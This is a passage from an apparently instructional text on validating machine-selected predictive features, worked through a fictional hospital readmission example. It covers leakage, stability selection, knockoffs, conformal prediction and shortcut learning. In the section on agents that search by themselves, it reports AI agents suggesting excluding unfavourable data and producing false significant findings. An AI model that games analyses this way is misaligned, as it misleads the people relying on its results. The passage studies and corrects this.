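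They then randomly reassigned the labels "tumor" and "normal", so that no gene could carry information about them. Selecting genes outside cross-validation still produced an error close to zero with 128 genes, while selecting them inside it gave 40% to 45%, as expected with random labels. With only 62 samples, the strongest of 2,000 useless features correlates with the outcome at about 0.43, so a handful of such features can fit the data almost perfectly. The hospital can run the same test by shuffling its readmission labels and repeating the whole analysis. If the AUC stays well above 0.5, some step is using data from the test patients.

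### Stability selection

Cross-validation scores the whole procedure fairly but does not identify which of the 30 features were selected by luck. In *Stability Selection* (2008), Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann proposed a method that limits the number of useless features. The hospital would draw a random half of its 800 training patients and run the lasso on them, lowering λ until 30 features have entered the model. It would repeat this on perhaps 100 random halves and keep only the features that entered in at least 75% of the runs.

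Let V be the number of useless features that the method keeps, q the average number selected in each half, π the required frequency, and p the number of candidates. The expected value of V then satisfies

E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p)

With p = 2,000, q = 30 and π = 0.75, this is 900 / (0.5 × 2,000) = 0.9. On average, the hospital would keep fewer than one useless feature.

Under the method's assumptions, a useless feature has a chance of at most q/p = 30/2,000 = 0.015 of entering the model in any one half of the patients. If the patients are split into two halves with no one in common, the chance that both halves select a given useless feature is at most 0.015² = 0.000225. A feature that enters in 75% of all halves must enter in both halves of at least 50% of such pairs, because the 25% of halves it misses can fall in at most 50% of the pairs. A useless feature enters in both halves of at most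 0.0225% of pairs on average. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can be far above its average, its chance of reaching 50% is at most 0.000225/0.5 = 0.00045. Multiplying by 2,000 features gives the bound of 0.9.

Selecting fewer features in each half tightens the bound quickly. With q = 10 it falls to 0.1. But *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) advises making q large enough for all the real features to be selected, and if there were 20 real features, a q of 10 would exclude some of them.

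The 0.015 in the argument rests on the assumptions that useless features all behave alike, so that none is more likely to be selected than another, and that the lasso does better than random guessing. *High-Dimensional Inference* (2014) calls the first assumption restrictive, though apparently far from necessary in practice. Later bounds by Rajen Shah and Richard Samworth need neither assumption, according to *Loss-guided Stability Selection* (2022).

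Machine-made features are likely to violate the original conditions, because a useless column that shares an input with a useful one will be selected more often than other useless columns. A good feature can also be missed if the table contains two nearly identical versions of it, because the lasso may pick each in about half of the draws, leaving both below the 75% threshold. Before selection starts, the hospital should therefore group near-duplicates and keep one from each group, without looking at the outcome.

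### Knockoffs

Another way to measure luck is to add features known to be useless and see how well they do. *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (Barber and Candès, 2014) introduced a method that gives every feature a fake copy, called a knockoff. The software makes the knockoffs from the feature columns, without using the outcome. The knockoffs must correlate with one another exactly as the originals do, and each must correlate with every other original just as its own original does. Within these limits, the software makes each knockoff as different from its original as it can.

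Shuffling each column would be simpler, but it would destroy the correlations between columns. A useless feature that is correlated with a real one predicts the outcome to some extent, so it would predict it much better than a shuffled copy of itself would. It has no such advantage over a knockoff, which has the same correlation with the real feature.

The analyst then fits the lasso to the originals and knockoffs together, starting with a very large λ and lowering it. Strong predictors enter the model early, at a high λ. Each pair gets a score W, whose size is the value of λ at which the first of the two entered. The score is positive if the original entered first and negative if the knockoff did. For a useless feature, the original and the knockoff are interchangeable, so the score is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of large negative scores therefore estimates how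 many useless features have equally large positive scores.

To hold the false discovery rate at 10%, the analyst chooses the smallest threshold t for which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.10

and keeps the features with W of at least t. If 40 features score above t and 3 score below −t, the ratio is 4/40 = 0.10, so the analyst can keep the 40 and expect about 4 to be useless.

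The guarantee requires a linear relation between the features and the outcome, normally distributed noise, and at least as many cases as features. The hospital has 800 training patients, 2,000 features and a yes-or-no outcome, so its data meet none of these requirements. A later version, model-X knockoffs, drops these conditions but requires the analyst to know the joint distribution of the features well enough to generate realistic copies.

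This is difficult for machine-made columns, because many are exact functions of others. If the table contains a patient's stay, the ward's average stay and the difference between them, any two of these columns determine the third. Each knockoff then has to be identical to its original, so comparing them is useless. The hospital would have to remove redundant columns before using either version. Stability selection is probably easier for a short list in which one false feature would be a nuisance. Knockoffs are more useful when dozens of features may be real and a known share of mistakes is acceptable.

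### How a held-out set wears out

The 200 held-out patients give an unbiased score for one feature that the hospital chose without using their data. If the hospital scores 20 features on these patients and keeps the best, it has used them to select that feature, and its score is biased upward. The best of 20 useless features would typically have an AUC of about 0.61 on these patients, and the best of 100 about 0.64.

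The damage is much greater when an analyst uses the held-out results to build a new feature. Suppose the hospital scores 100 useless, unrelated features on the held-out patients, reverses each one that has an AUC below 0.5, and adds them together. Each reversal improves a feature's score only a little, but the improvements add up. The combined feature would have an AUC of about 0.87 on these 200 patients and 0.5 on anyone else. An analyst could accidentally do the same over several months by keeping every small change that raised the held-out score.

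Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a way to slow this down in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). The analyst can use the training data freely but reaches the held-out data only through a program called Thresholdout. For each question, such as what share of patients a model classifies correctly, the program computes the answer on both datasets. If the answers are close, it returns the one from the training data, which the analyst could have worked out anyway. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out answer with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. It also adds noise to the threshold and stops answering when the budget runs out.

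Suppose the threshold is 4 points. If a model is right for 86% of training patients and 85% of held-out ones, the analyst gets the answer 86% and uses none of the budget. If a model scores 97% and 83%, the analyst gets an answer near 83% and uses one unit of the budget. An analyst can therefore ask many questions as long as the models aren't badly overfitted.

The guarantee comes from differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the answers. If no single patient's record has much effect, the analyst cannot fit a model to the peculiarities of those patients. For a budget B, noise level σ and n held-out patients, the limit is 2B/(σn), and smaller values are better. With a budget of 10 and noise of 0.05, the limit is 0.02 for 20,000 patients but 2 for the hospital's 200, which is too large to guarantee anything useful. A hospital of this size would do better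 to choose one feature and test it once on the held-out patients.

### Agents that search by themselves

AI agents that write and run their own analysis code make it easy to try many analyses without keeping count. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps staff run experiments comparing two versions of a product. In several sessions, the agent suggested ways to get a positive result, such as leaving out days with unfavorable readings.

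Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, measured how often such searches mislead. They simulated 2,000-participant trials of an employment program that had no effect on any of nine outcomes, each recorded after 6 and 12 months. They asked four agents for a compelling and defensible finding, and the agents reported a statistically significant result in 54% to 98% of trials, depending on the model. Testing each of the 18 outcomes once would produce at least one such result in about 60% of trials if the outcomes were independent, and the agents could also restrict the sample or change the regression.

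Bonferroni's correction depends on the number of tests, but it is unclear what counts as a test when an agent looks at the data before deciding what to try. Some agents applied their own corrections, but these did not solve the problem because the agents had chosen which tests to correct for after seeing the data.

Gunsilius and colleagues instead make use of the fact that an agent is a program and can start again from the same prompt. They draw many subsamples of the data and compute the p-value of the agent's chosen analysis on each. They then run the agent afresh on subsamples where that p-value is at least as good as the original one, and on others where it is worse. If a₁ and a₀ are the shares of these runs in which the agent chooses the same analysis again, and u is the p-value it first reported, then

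corrected p-value = u·a₁ / (u·a₁ + (1 − u)·a₀)

If an agent ignores the results, it chooses the same analysis again equally often in favorable subsamples and in the others, and the correction leaves its p-value unchanged. The agent with the 98% rate of false findings chose its analysis again in 10.1% of the favorable subsamples and 0.31% of the others, so the correction raises a reported p-value of 0.01 to about 0.25. This lowered the agent's rate of false findings to 5.1%, close to the intended 5%.

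The method needs many new runs, 640 for each analysis in that test, and it relies on the agents to describe accurately what they did. It also misses real effects. When the simulated program raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test chosen in advance detected the increase in 79% of trials and the corrected test in about 50%. Naming the feature and the test beforehand is therefore better when possible.

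Reviewing the finished analysis cannot replace these precautions. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents assigned different personas reached different conclusions from the same data, although AI and human reviewers found no major errors in their work. The reviewers judged each analysis by itself and did not consider how many others the agent could have reported. Agents can at least log every step, which human analysts rarely do. If the hospital uses an agent to find features, it should save the complete log and keep the held-out patients' records where the agent cannot read them.

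### What a feature has shown by passing

The ordering-times feature had an AUC of 0.74 on 200 patients whose data were not used to choose it. In this group, which had 30 readmissions, a useless feature's AUC would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.057, so 0.74 is 4.2 standard deviations above chance. A single useless feature would score this high less than once in 10,000 attempts. If the hospital tested on these patients only once and made no other mistake with the data, the association is almost certainly real among patients like these.

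Selecting a feature does not show what it measures or that it matters more than the features left out. *Outcome prediction based on microarray analysis* recounts that, on the same leukemia data, one group of researchers used a filter and selected 50 genes, while another used a wrapper and selected 8. When many features carry overlapping information, quite different selections can predict about equally well, and small changes in the data can determine which features are selected.

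Knockoffs come somewhat closer to addressing what a feature means, because they test whether it adds information beyond the other columns in the table. But they can't account for anything the table leaves out. Suppose crowding on a ward delays laboratory orders and also leads staff to send patients home too early. If the hospital doesn't record crowding, the ordering-times feature will pass the test because it stands in for crowding.

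## Checking that a test score is not an error of method

The ordering-times feature's AUC of 0.74 is far above what luck would produce, provided the hospital made no other mistake with its data. The most common such mistake is leakage, where training or selection uses information that would not be available when the hospital makes real predictions. A leaky feature can pass every test for luck, because its relation to the outcome in the records is real. Automatic search makes the problem worse, because if even one of 2,000 columns contains a trace of the outcome, it will probably predict better than the others, and the software will select it.

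### How common leakage is

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 reviews in which researchers had looked for errors in their own field's use of machine learning. The reviews came from 17 fields and listed 294 affected papers, and every review reported leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight kinds, in three groups:

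- The training and test data are not properly separate. Researchers may have no test set at all, preprocess all the data together, select features on all the data, or have duplicates on both sides.
- The model uses a feature that it should not have, such as a stand-in for the outcome.
- The test data differ from the cases the claim is about. They may be older than the training data, come from the same people, or leave out difficult cases.

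A reanalysis of research on predicting civil wars shows how much leakage can matter. Of 124 papers, 12 predicted civil war, used separate test data and shared their complete code and data. Four of the 12 contained leakage, and they were the only four that claimed complex models beat logistic regression. One filled in missing values in the training and test data together, two misused a dataset whose missing values had already been filled in, and the fourth used proxies for the outcome. After correction, the complex models were no better than logistic regression in three of these papers, and in the other their lead in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01.

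By May 2024, the running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 41 reviews, covering 648 affected papers in 30 fields. These totals do not show how common leakage is, because some reviews examined a single paper and others more than a hundred. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* suggests that the true number of affected papers is far higher, since systematic searches in many fields find leakage in most of the papers sampled. Two newer counts, described below, found leakage in about 40% and 65% of the studies examined.

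### Inputs recorded after the outcome

The hospital should first check when each input became available. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict whether patients would die in hospital, using only the diagnosis codes that hospitals assign for billing. A logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.976 on admissions kept out of training. Among its strongest predictors were cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. Staff finalize these codes only after the stay ends, so the model could not have made its predictions while they were still useful. Of 92 published studies that predicted an outcome of the same stay from the database they used or its predecessor, 37 used the codes as inputs, despite warnings against this in the documentation of both databases.

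The usual signs of this error are a score that seems too good for the problem and top features that look like consequences of the outcome. Only the first sign is visible when a feature is opaque. The error can be hard to see even when a feature is readable. In one model that Ramadan and colleagues trained, the code for a minor injury to the cornea was the 17th most important. They suspect that staff record such minor problems mainly when a patient is stable, which would make the code a sign of survival.

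The hospital can check the timing without knowing what its feature measures. It lists the raw entries that go into the formula, deletes any stored after the moment of prediction, and recomputes the feature. If the AUC falls sharply, the feature was leaking. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using the time of storage because other dates can mislead. For example, coders add the label "present on admission" after they have assigned the diagnosis codes.

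Checking when features were recorded does not always catch an error of method, and an explanation of what they measure can help. *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning* (Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos, 2021) criticized a model that predicted who would develop high blood pressure within a year, with an AUC of 0.87. Five of its six most important features were drugs for high blood pressure. The prescriptions may well have been recorded in time, but they suggest that many of these patients already had the condition and had not yet been diagnosed. Somebody has to know what the columns mean to recognize this, and might have missed it if the same prescriptions had been combined with ten other columns in a formula.

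### The same people on both sides of the split

A model can score well on a test case by recognizing it from its training data. *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* (Racz and Csukly, 2026) examined 95 articles on detecting schizophrenia from recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Researchers usually cut each recording into pieces a few seconds long. If they divide the pieces at random, the same person appears in both the training and test data, and the model can identify the person instead of the illness. In about 65% of the articles, researchers made this mistake or selected features before splitting the data.

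A large drop in accuracy when researchers split the data by person instead of by piece is a sign that the higher score is an error of method. Racz and Csukly ran the same analyses with both kinds of split on recordings from 14 patients and 14 healthy people. A model built from decision trees classified 97.5% of the pieces correctly when they split by piece and 64.7% when they split by person. The accuracy of a recent model pretrained on a very large collection of recordings also fell, from 98.3% to 73.1% on the same data.

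Splitting by person may not prevent leakage if the data contain near-duplicates. *bioLeak* (2026), which describes software for detecting leakage, found almost identical samples in different public studies of gene activity, probably because some patients appeared in more than one study. The hospital can search for held-out rows that nearly match a training row, remove them, and score the model again.

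Data from several hospitals or wards raise a similar problem, but the right split between training and test data depends on how the feature will be used. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues mention that patient ID numbers can predict cancer in data from several hospitals, because patients at a cancer hospital have similar numbers. If a hospital wants to rank next month's patients on the same wards, it can include those wards in both the training and test data. If it wants to use the feature on new wards, it has to test on wards that were kept entirely out of training.

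### Time and preprocessing

A random split also mixes earlier and later patients. The model may then predict more accurately for a held-out patient from March because it trained on patients who were on the ward that same week, which won't be possible for future patients. The hospital should train on patients who went home early in the period and test on those who went home later. If the score is lower on the later patients, either the random split overstated the model's accuracy or conditions have changed. In both cases, the lower score is a better estimate of how the model will perform next month.

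*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) estimated the size of such effects by running correct and leaky versions of the same analyses on 2,047 datasets. On 14 datasets with genuine dates, ignoring time raised the AUC by 0.023 on average. Rescaling columns using the test data, which textbooks often warn against, had almost no effect. The AUC changed by less than 0.01 in each of the nine comparisons Roth lists for this kind of preprocessing.

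Preprocessing is much more dangerous when it uses the outcome or copies rows. Suppose the hospital replaces each ward's name with the share of its patients who returned. On a ward where one of five patients returned, the share is 20%. If that patient is in the held-out data, the share among the training patients is 0%, so the 20% includes the outcome the model is meant to predict. On 1,208 datasets, this kind of encoding raised the AUC by 0.021. Some analysts also copy rare positive cases to balance the data. If they do so before splitting, copies of the same case end up in both the training and held-out data. In datasets cut down to 1,000 rows, the size of the hospital's dataset, this raised the AUC by about 0.08.

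These results come from one preprint and do not cover filling in missing values, which caused problems in the civil war studies. The simplest precaution is to fit every preprocessing step on the training patients alone and then apply it unchanged to the others. If the score then falls noticeably, part of the original score was an artifact.

The error bars need checking too. Roth found that the usual 95% intervals from five-fold cross-validation contained the AUC measured on a large separate sample only 55% of the time. This happens because the folds share most of their training data, so their scores are not independent. Uncertainty is also greater when there are few positive cases. Kapoor and Narayanan recomputed the uncertainty for a civil war model tested on only 11 outbreaks. Its AUC was 0.85, with a 95% interval from 0.66 to 0.95.

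### Negative controls

A negative control is a test that only a meaningful feature should pass. The easiest is to shuffle the readmission labels, as Ambroise and McLachlan did with their tissue labels, and check that the AUC falls to about 0.5.

In the schizophrenia data, shuffling the labels by person exposes a leaky analysis. All of a person's pieces still share a label, so the analysis scores well on meaningless labels by recognizing the person. Shuffling the labels of individual pieces would give one person's recordings contradictory labels, so recognizing the person would no longer help and a leaky analysis would pass. No kind of shuffling reveals an input recorded after the outcome. Shuffling breaks that input's relation to the outcome just as it breaks a genuine predictor's, so the AUC is 0.5 either way.

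To check for that error, it helps to test the feature on an outcome it should not predict. Suppose 12 of the 150 readmitted patients came back because they were passengers in road accidents. The laboratory orders from their first stay should not predict this, so the AUC for these 12 against the 850 patients who did not return should be near 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.08. If it is also 0.74, the feature probably contains some information about the readmission itself.

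### Random genes that predict survival

The third control replaces the feature with random ones of the same kind, and is best known from cancer research. Researchers often identify a set of genes, called a signature, whose activity changes with some biological mechanism in mice or cell cultures. They then show that the signature predicts how long patients live, and conclude that the mechanism matters in human cancer.

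Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011), in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, tested this reasoning on 295 patients. They reduced each signature to one number per patient, split the patients at the median, and compared survival between the two halves. They began with three signatures with no evident connection to cancer, including one for the effects of laughter after a meal and one for social defeat in mice. All three predicted survival at the usual level of significance.

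They then compared each of 47 published breast cancer signatures with 1,000 random gene sets of the same size. Twenty-eight of the 47 did not do significantly better than the random sets, and 11 did worse than the median random set. Over 90% of the random sets with more than 100 genes predicted survival with a p-value below 0.05.

Tumors whose cells divide quickly tend to be more dangerous, and cell division affects a large part of the genome. Venet and colleagues built an index of cell division from 131 genes chosen using healthy tissue. In the tumors, 58% of all measured genes correlated with this index, so almost any large set of genes contains information about how fast the tumor is growing. Most of the signatures lost nearly all their predictive power when Venet and colleagues removed the part of each gene's activity that the index could predict, but not when they removed only the known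 cell-division genes.

*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* argues that the three unrelated signatures predicted only weakly and in a single group of patients, and that a random signature should fail in other groups. Random signatures would be expected to fail there if they succeeded by luck, but they succeed because they measure cell division, which also matters in other patients. In a second group, Venet and colleagues found that 45% to 52% of gene sets from a general library still predicted outcome, and that at most 31% of the published signatures beat the best 5% of random ones.

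This control is hard but possible to pass. *Expression Profiling of Mitochondrial Voltage-Dependent Anion Channel-1 Associated Genes Predicts Recurrence-Free Survival* reports a signature that outperformed 1,000 random signatures of equal size, with p-values of 0.038 for breast cancer, 0.035 for colon cancer and 0.001 for lung cancer.

Venet and colleagues stress that their result does not show whether a signature is useful in the clinic. A signature that does no better than random genes can still predict survival accurately, but its success is not evidence for the mechanism in its name. The hospital could run the same control by applying its formula's operations to randomly chosen time columns. If 300 of 1,000 such features reached an AUC of 0.74 on the held-out patients, the p-value would be (300 + 1)/(1,000 + 1), or about 0.30. The ordering-times feature might still be good for ranking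 patients, but its score would not support a theory based on its particular formula. The hospital could also look for one simple quantity, such as length of stay, that all these features reflect.

### Calibration

The hospital often needs a probability as well as a ranking to act on a prediction. A model is calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 20% risk, about 20% are readmitted. To check this, the hospital can sort its 200 held-out patients by predicted risk, divide them into five groups of 40, and count the readmissions in each group.

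| Average predicted risk | Returned, out of 40 | Observed share |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1 | 2.5% |
| 8% | 3 | 7.5% |
| 15% | 5 | 12.5% |
| 28% | 8 | 20% |
| 50% | 13 | 32.5% |

This model ranks patients fairly well but overestimates the high risks. The hospital can correct it by fitting a curve that maps predicted risks to observed ones, using patients whose data were not used in training. A rising curve leaves the order of the patients, and therefore the AUC, unchanged. Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful, since a model that gives everybody a 15% risk is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell patients apart.

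### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns the output of any model into a set of possible outcomes that contains the true one with a chosen probability, 1 − α. The common version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Set aside n calibration patients before building the model.
2. Give each of them a score for how badly the model predicted the actual outcome, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to that outcome.
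3. Sort the scores and let q be the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new patient, predict the set of all outcomes whose score would be at most q.

Suppose the hospital sets aside 199 of its 800 training patients and chooses α = 0.10. The cutoff is then the 180th smallest score, because 200 × 0.9 = 180. If that score is 0.70, each prediction set contains every outcome to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.30. For a patient with an 8% risk, the set contains only "will not return". For a patient with a 35% risk, it contains both outcomes, so neither can be ruled out at this level of confidence.

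The guarantee assumes that the calibration patients and the new patient are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they might have arrived is equally probable. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) explains that, with n calibration patients, the new patient's score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to n + 1. With 199 calibration patients, the score has a 180/200, or 90%, chance of being among the lowest 180 of 200, and ties can only raise this chance. The prediction set contains the true outcome whenever the score is among those 180.

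The argument doesn't depend on what the features measure or whether the model is any good. Calibration likewise only compares predicted risks with observed frequencies, so both methods work for an opaque feature as they do for age. The guarantee holds even if a feature is useless, but the sets become uninformative. For example, a model that gave every patient a 15% risk would produce a set containing both outcomes each time.

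*An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that the guarantee is an average over all patients, and this can hide serious failures. Suppose 30 of the 199 calibration patients returned and the model gave nobody a risk above 70%. The 19 scores above 0.70 must then all belong to patients who returned. The sets are right for 180 of the 199 patients, as promised, but wrong for 19 of the 30 who returned, the patients the hospital most wanted to find. The hospital can avoid this by computing a separate q for each outcome, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) covers, but more sets will then contain both outcomes.

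The assumption of exchangeability is the harder limit. If new ordering software arrives in January, patients from before and after are no longer exchangeable, and the 90% guarantee may not hold. This is Goodman's problem again, because the guarantee assumes that moment t makes no difference. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) gives a weaker bound, 1 − α − η, where η allows for departures from exchangeability. But to use it, the hospital would need to know how large the departure is, which is hard to judge when nobody understands how the feature relates to the outcome.

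### What the hospital finds

A leak in the ordering-times feature would be hard to spot, because the times of laboratory orders can predict a patient's health even without a leak. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 118 of 174 laboratory tests, the timing of the order predicted survival more accurately than the test result did.

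The invented hospital compares its order times with the times at which the system stored them, and finds that some orders were placed after the patient had left and returned. Staff on a few wards had reopened returning patients' old files instead of starting new ones, so the first orders of the second stay were added to the list for the first. For these patients, the longest gap between orders includes the days at home. In several cases the gap is longer than the whole stay, but nobody had noticed because they didn't know what values to expect from the feature.

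The error affects 9 of the 30 readmitted patients in the held-out data. Their values are so high that each ranks above all 170 patients who did not return, which accounts for 9 × 170 = 1,530 of the 3,774 correctly ranked pairs. The other 21 readmitted patients are ranked correctly in 2,244 of 3,570 pairs, an AUC of 0.63. If the nine rank like the other 21 once the hospital removes the late entries, the feature's true AUC is about 0.63. That is 2.3 standard deviations above chance, and a useless feature would score that high about once in 80 attempts.

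Shuffling the labels would have missed this error. Calibration and conformal prediction would have missed it too, because the calibration patients' records contain the same late entries. A new patient's record has no such entries on the day the patient goes home, so new patients are not exchangeable with the old ones, and the model would underestimate the risk of many who will return.

The search may have chosen this feature only because of the leak, so correcting it alone is not enough. The hospital has to rebuild all 2,000 features from entries stored before each patient went home and repeat the selection on the training patients. It should then test the selected feature on patients who have gone home since, because it has already examined the old held-out group closely.

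## Finding out whether a feature will fail on other data

Suppose the hospital rebuilds its 2,000 features without the late entries and repeats the selection. The software again chooses the ordering-times feature. Of the 400 patients who have gone home since, 60 came back. For these 400 patients, the feature has an AUC of 0.65, which is 3.7 standard deviations above chance. The hospital now has good evidence that the feature can rank its own patients, but almost no evidence that it would work at a hospital across town with different staff, patients and software.

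Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to test a feature and the data it is later applied to. A shortcut is a feature, like the space above the shoulders in the Covid X-rays, that predicts the outcome in the data at hand because of a circumstance that may not hold elsewhere. Unlike leakage, a shortcut uses information that is available when the hospital makes the prediction. Its relation to the outcome is also real in the original source, so it can pass every check on data from that source.

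### Recognizing the hospital instead of the disease

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays to train and test neural networks. The images came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. A network trained on Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.802 on new patients from Mount Sinai and 0.717 on patients from the NIH. A network trained on NIH images had an AUC of 0.750 on new NIH patients and 0.695 on patients from Mount Sinai. A third, trained on images from both, reached 0.931 on new patients from the same two places but only 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

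The score of 0.931 is odd because the network reached only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients and 0.733 on the NIH patients when each group was tested alone. This is because 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed signs of pneumonia, compared with 1% of the NIH images. In about 74% of the pairs that make up the combined AUC, the patient with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the one without it from the NIH. Someone who ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient would get all those pairs right without looking at the lungs. In another 25% of pairs, both patients come from the same place, and guessing gets half of them right. The resulting AUC is about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this ranking.

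A network can easily learn where an image comes from. Zech and colleagues trained one that correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It partly used the metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right, but most regions of an image were enough alone to identify its source.

To test whether the networks relied on this, Zech and colleagues built five groups of 20,000 patients, each drawn half from one site and half from the other. The overall rate of pneumonia was the same in every group, and only the split of cases between the two sites varied.

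| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, new patients from both places | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on images from familiar hospitals, but networks trained on the unbalanced groups did worse in Indiana than the one trained on the balanced group. Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so each figure in the last column is uncertain by about 0.09, but that uncertainty is too small to explain the gaps between the columns.

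Other researchers have since found many shortcuts in medical images. *SHORTKIT-ML* lists several, including a scanner's identity that predicted hip fractures, and notes that shortcuts in a large pretrained model can spread to every system built on it. According to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, Hill and colleagues trained a network in 2024 that predicted from knee X-rays, with moderate accuracy, which patients avoid refried beans. A knee presumably doesn't show what a person eats, but an X-ray can contain traces of where it was taken and of the patient's age, sex or background, all of which may be related to diet. The experiment works like the negative controls described earlier, and it suggests that moderate accuracy on a medical outcome is weak evidence that a network has found anything medical.

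### Equal scores, different models

Using the hospital as a cue raised the pneumonia networks' scores, but a model can also pick up a shortcut that doesn't improve its score. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models with equally good held-out scores. Which model it produces then depends on something arbitrary, such as the random numbers used to start training.

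Their simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic. Each infected person passes on the disease at a rate of β per day and stays infectious for D days on average. While nearly everybody is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine this difference but not β or D separately. The rate is 0.2 both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 (0.3 − 0.1) and when β = 0.7 and D = 2 (0.7 − 0.5), so these two models fit the first weeks equally well. But the share of the population infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R = βD is the number of people each early case infects. The first model has R = 3 and predicts a peak of 30%, while the second has R = 1.4 and predicts less than 5%. More data from the first weeks would not distinguish them, which makes this a realistic version of Goodman's riddle.

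The same thing happens in large neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting numbers. The copies' accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones. Copies of a larger model, first trained on a much bigger collection of images, were more accurate, but their accuracy still varied more on most kinds of distorted images than on ordinary ones.

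Even linear models can be underspecified. In another experiment, D'Amour and colleagues used them to predict pressure inside the eye from genetic variants. Many variants are near-duplicates of one another, so analysts usually group them and keep one from each group. The researchers made this choice in 1,000 different ways. The resulting models did about equally well on British participants, but their scores varied far more on non-British participants, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.135. If the hospital followed the earlier advice about near-duplicates, it made a similar choice, which barely affects the score on its own wards but could matter a great deal elsewhere.

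The hospital can find out which of these problems a model has by training it several times, with different random numbers or different members of each group of near-duplicates, and comparing the versions on data from another source. If all of them fail in the same way, using the shortcut probably improves accuracy on the original data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin cancer model that relied on the ink with which surgeons had marked suspicious lesions. Ignoring the ink would have lowered the model's score, so retraining it on those images would not have helped. If the versions disagree, the training data don't determine whether the model relies on the shortcut, and the hospital may be able to require better behavior without losing accuracy.

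### Testing by site, period and subgroup

A hospital can test whether a feature will fail on other data without knowing what the feature measures. The most direct test is to leave out a whole hospital or ward, build the model on the others, score it on the one left out, and repeat this for each one. To test the feature on other periods, the hospital can use the split by date described earlier. It should also score subgroups separately, such as men and women or surgical and medical patients, because a good average can hide a group for which the feature fails.

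Small groups limit what these tests can show. On a ward with 40 test patients, 5 of whom returned, a useless feature's AUC has a standard deviation of 0.14, so the hospital could not tell an AUC of 0.65 from guessing. With ten such wards, at least one would probably have an alarmingly low AUC by chance. The hospital should combine similar wards or wait for more patients before drawing conclusions about any one ward.

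A model's predicted probabilities can fail as well as its ranking. When Zech and colleagues moved their networks between hospitals, the probabilities became badly wrong because pneumonia was much more common at Mount Sinai. The hospital should therefore check calibration at each new site. Data from a few hundred local patients may be enough to correct it.

A lower score at a new site doesn't prove that the feature is a shortcut, because the new patients may be harder to tell apart or the people there may record the outcome differently. At Mount Sinai, the software that labeled the images counted pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, which probably accounts for some of the 34%. A good score isn't conclusive either. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) points out that when the training data leave several solutions open, a model may do well on one other dataset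 by accident and still fail on the next.

D'Amour and colleagues saw this happen suddenly among ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease. Two versions were almost equally well calibrated on images from each of the four camera types used in training, but their calibration differed markedly on a fifth type. Someone who found no problem with the first four would have had some reason to expect none with the fifth.

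### Changing or removing the suspected circumstance

Someone who suspects a particular shortcut can test for it directly. One way is to change something about a case that shouldn't affect the prediction and see whether it does. Another is to collect cases where the suspected shortcut is absent and test the predictions on them.

D'Amour and colleagues used the first method on a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, trained on the records of 703,782 American veterans. They suspected that the model relied on when staff ordered tests. Most patients have their creatinine, a measure of kidney function, tested routinely in the morning, while patients who need closer watching have extra tests at other times. They shifted each patient's record by a fixed number of hours, and in a second experiment also removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Across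 15 versions of the model, performance fell and became more variable, especially when they made both changes. Two versions that differed only in their random starting numbers changed their decisions for mostly different cases.

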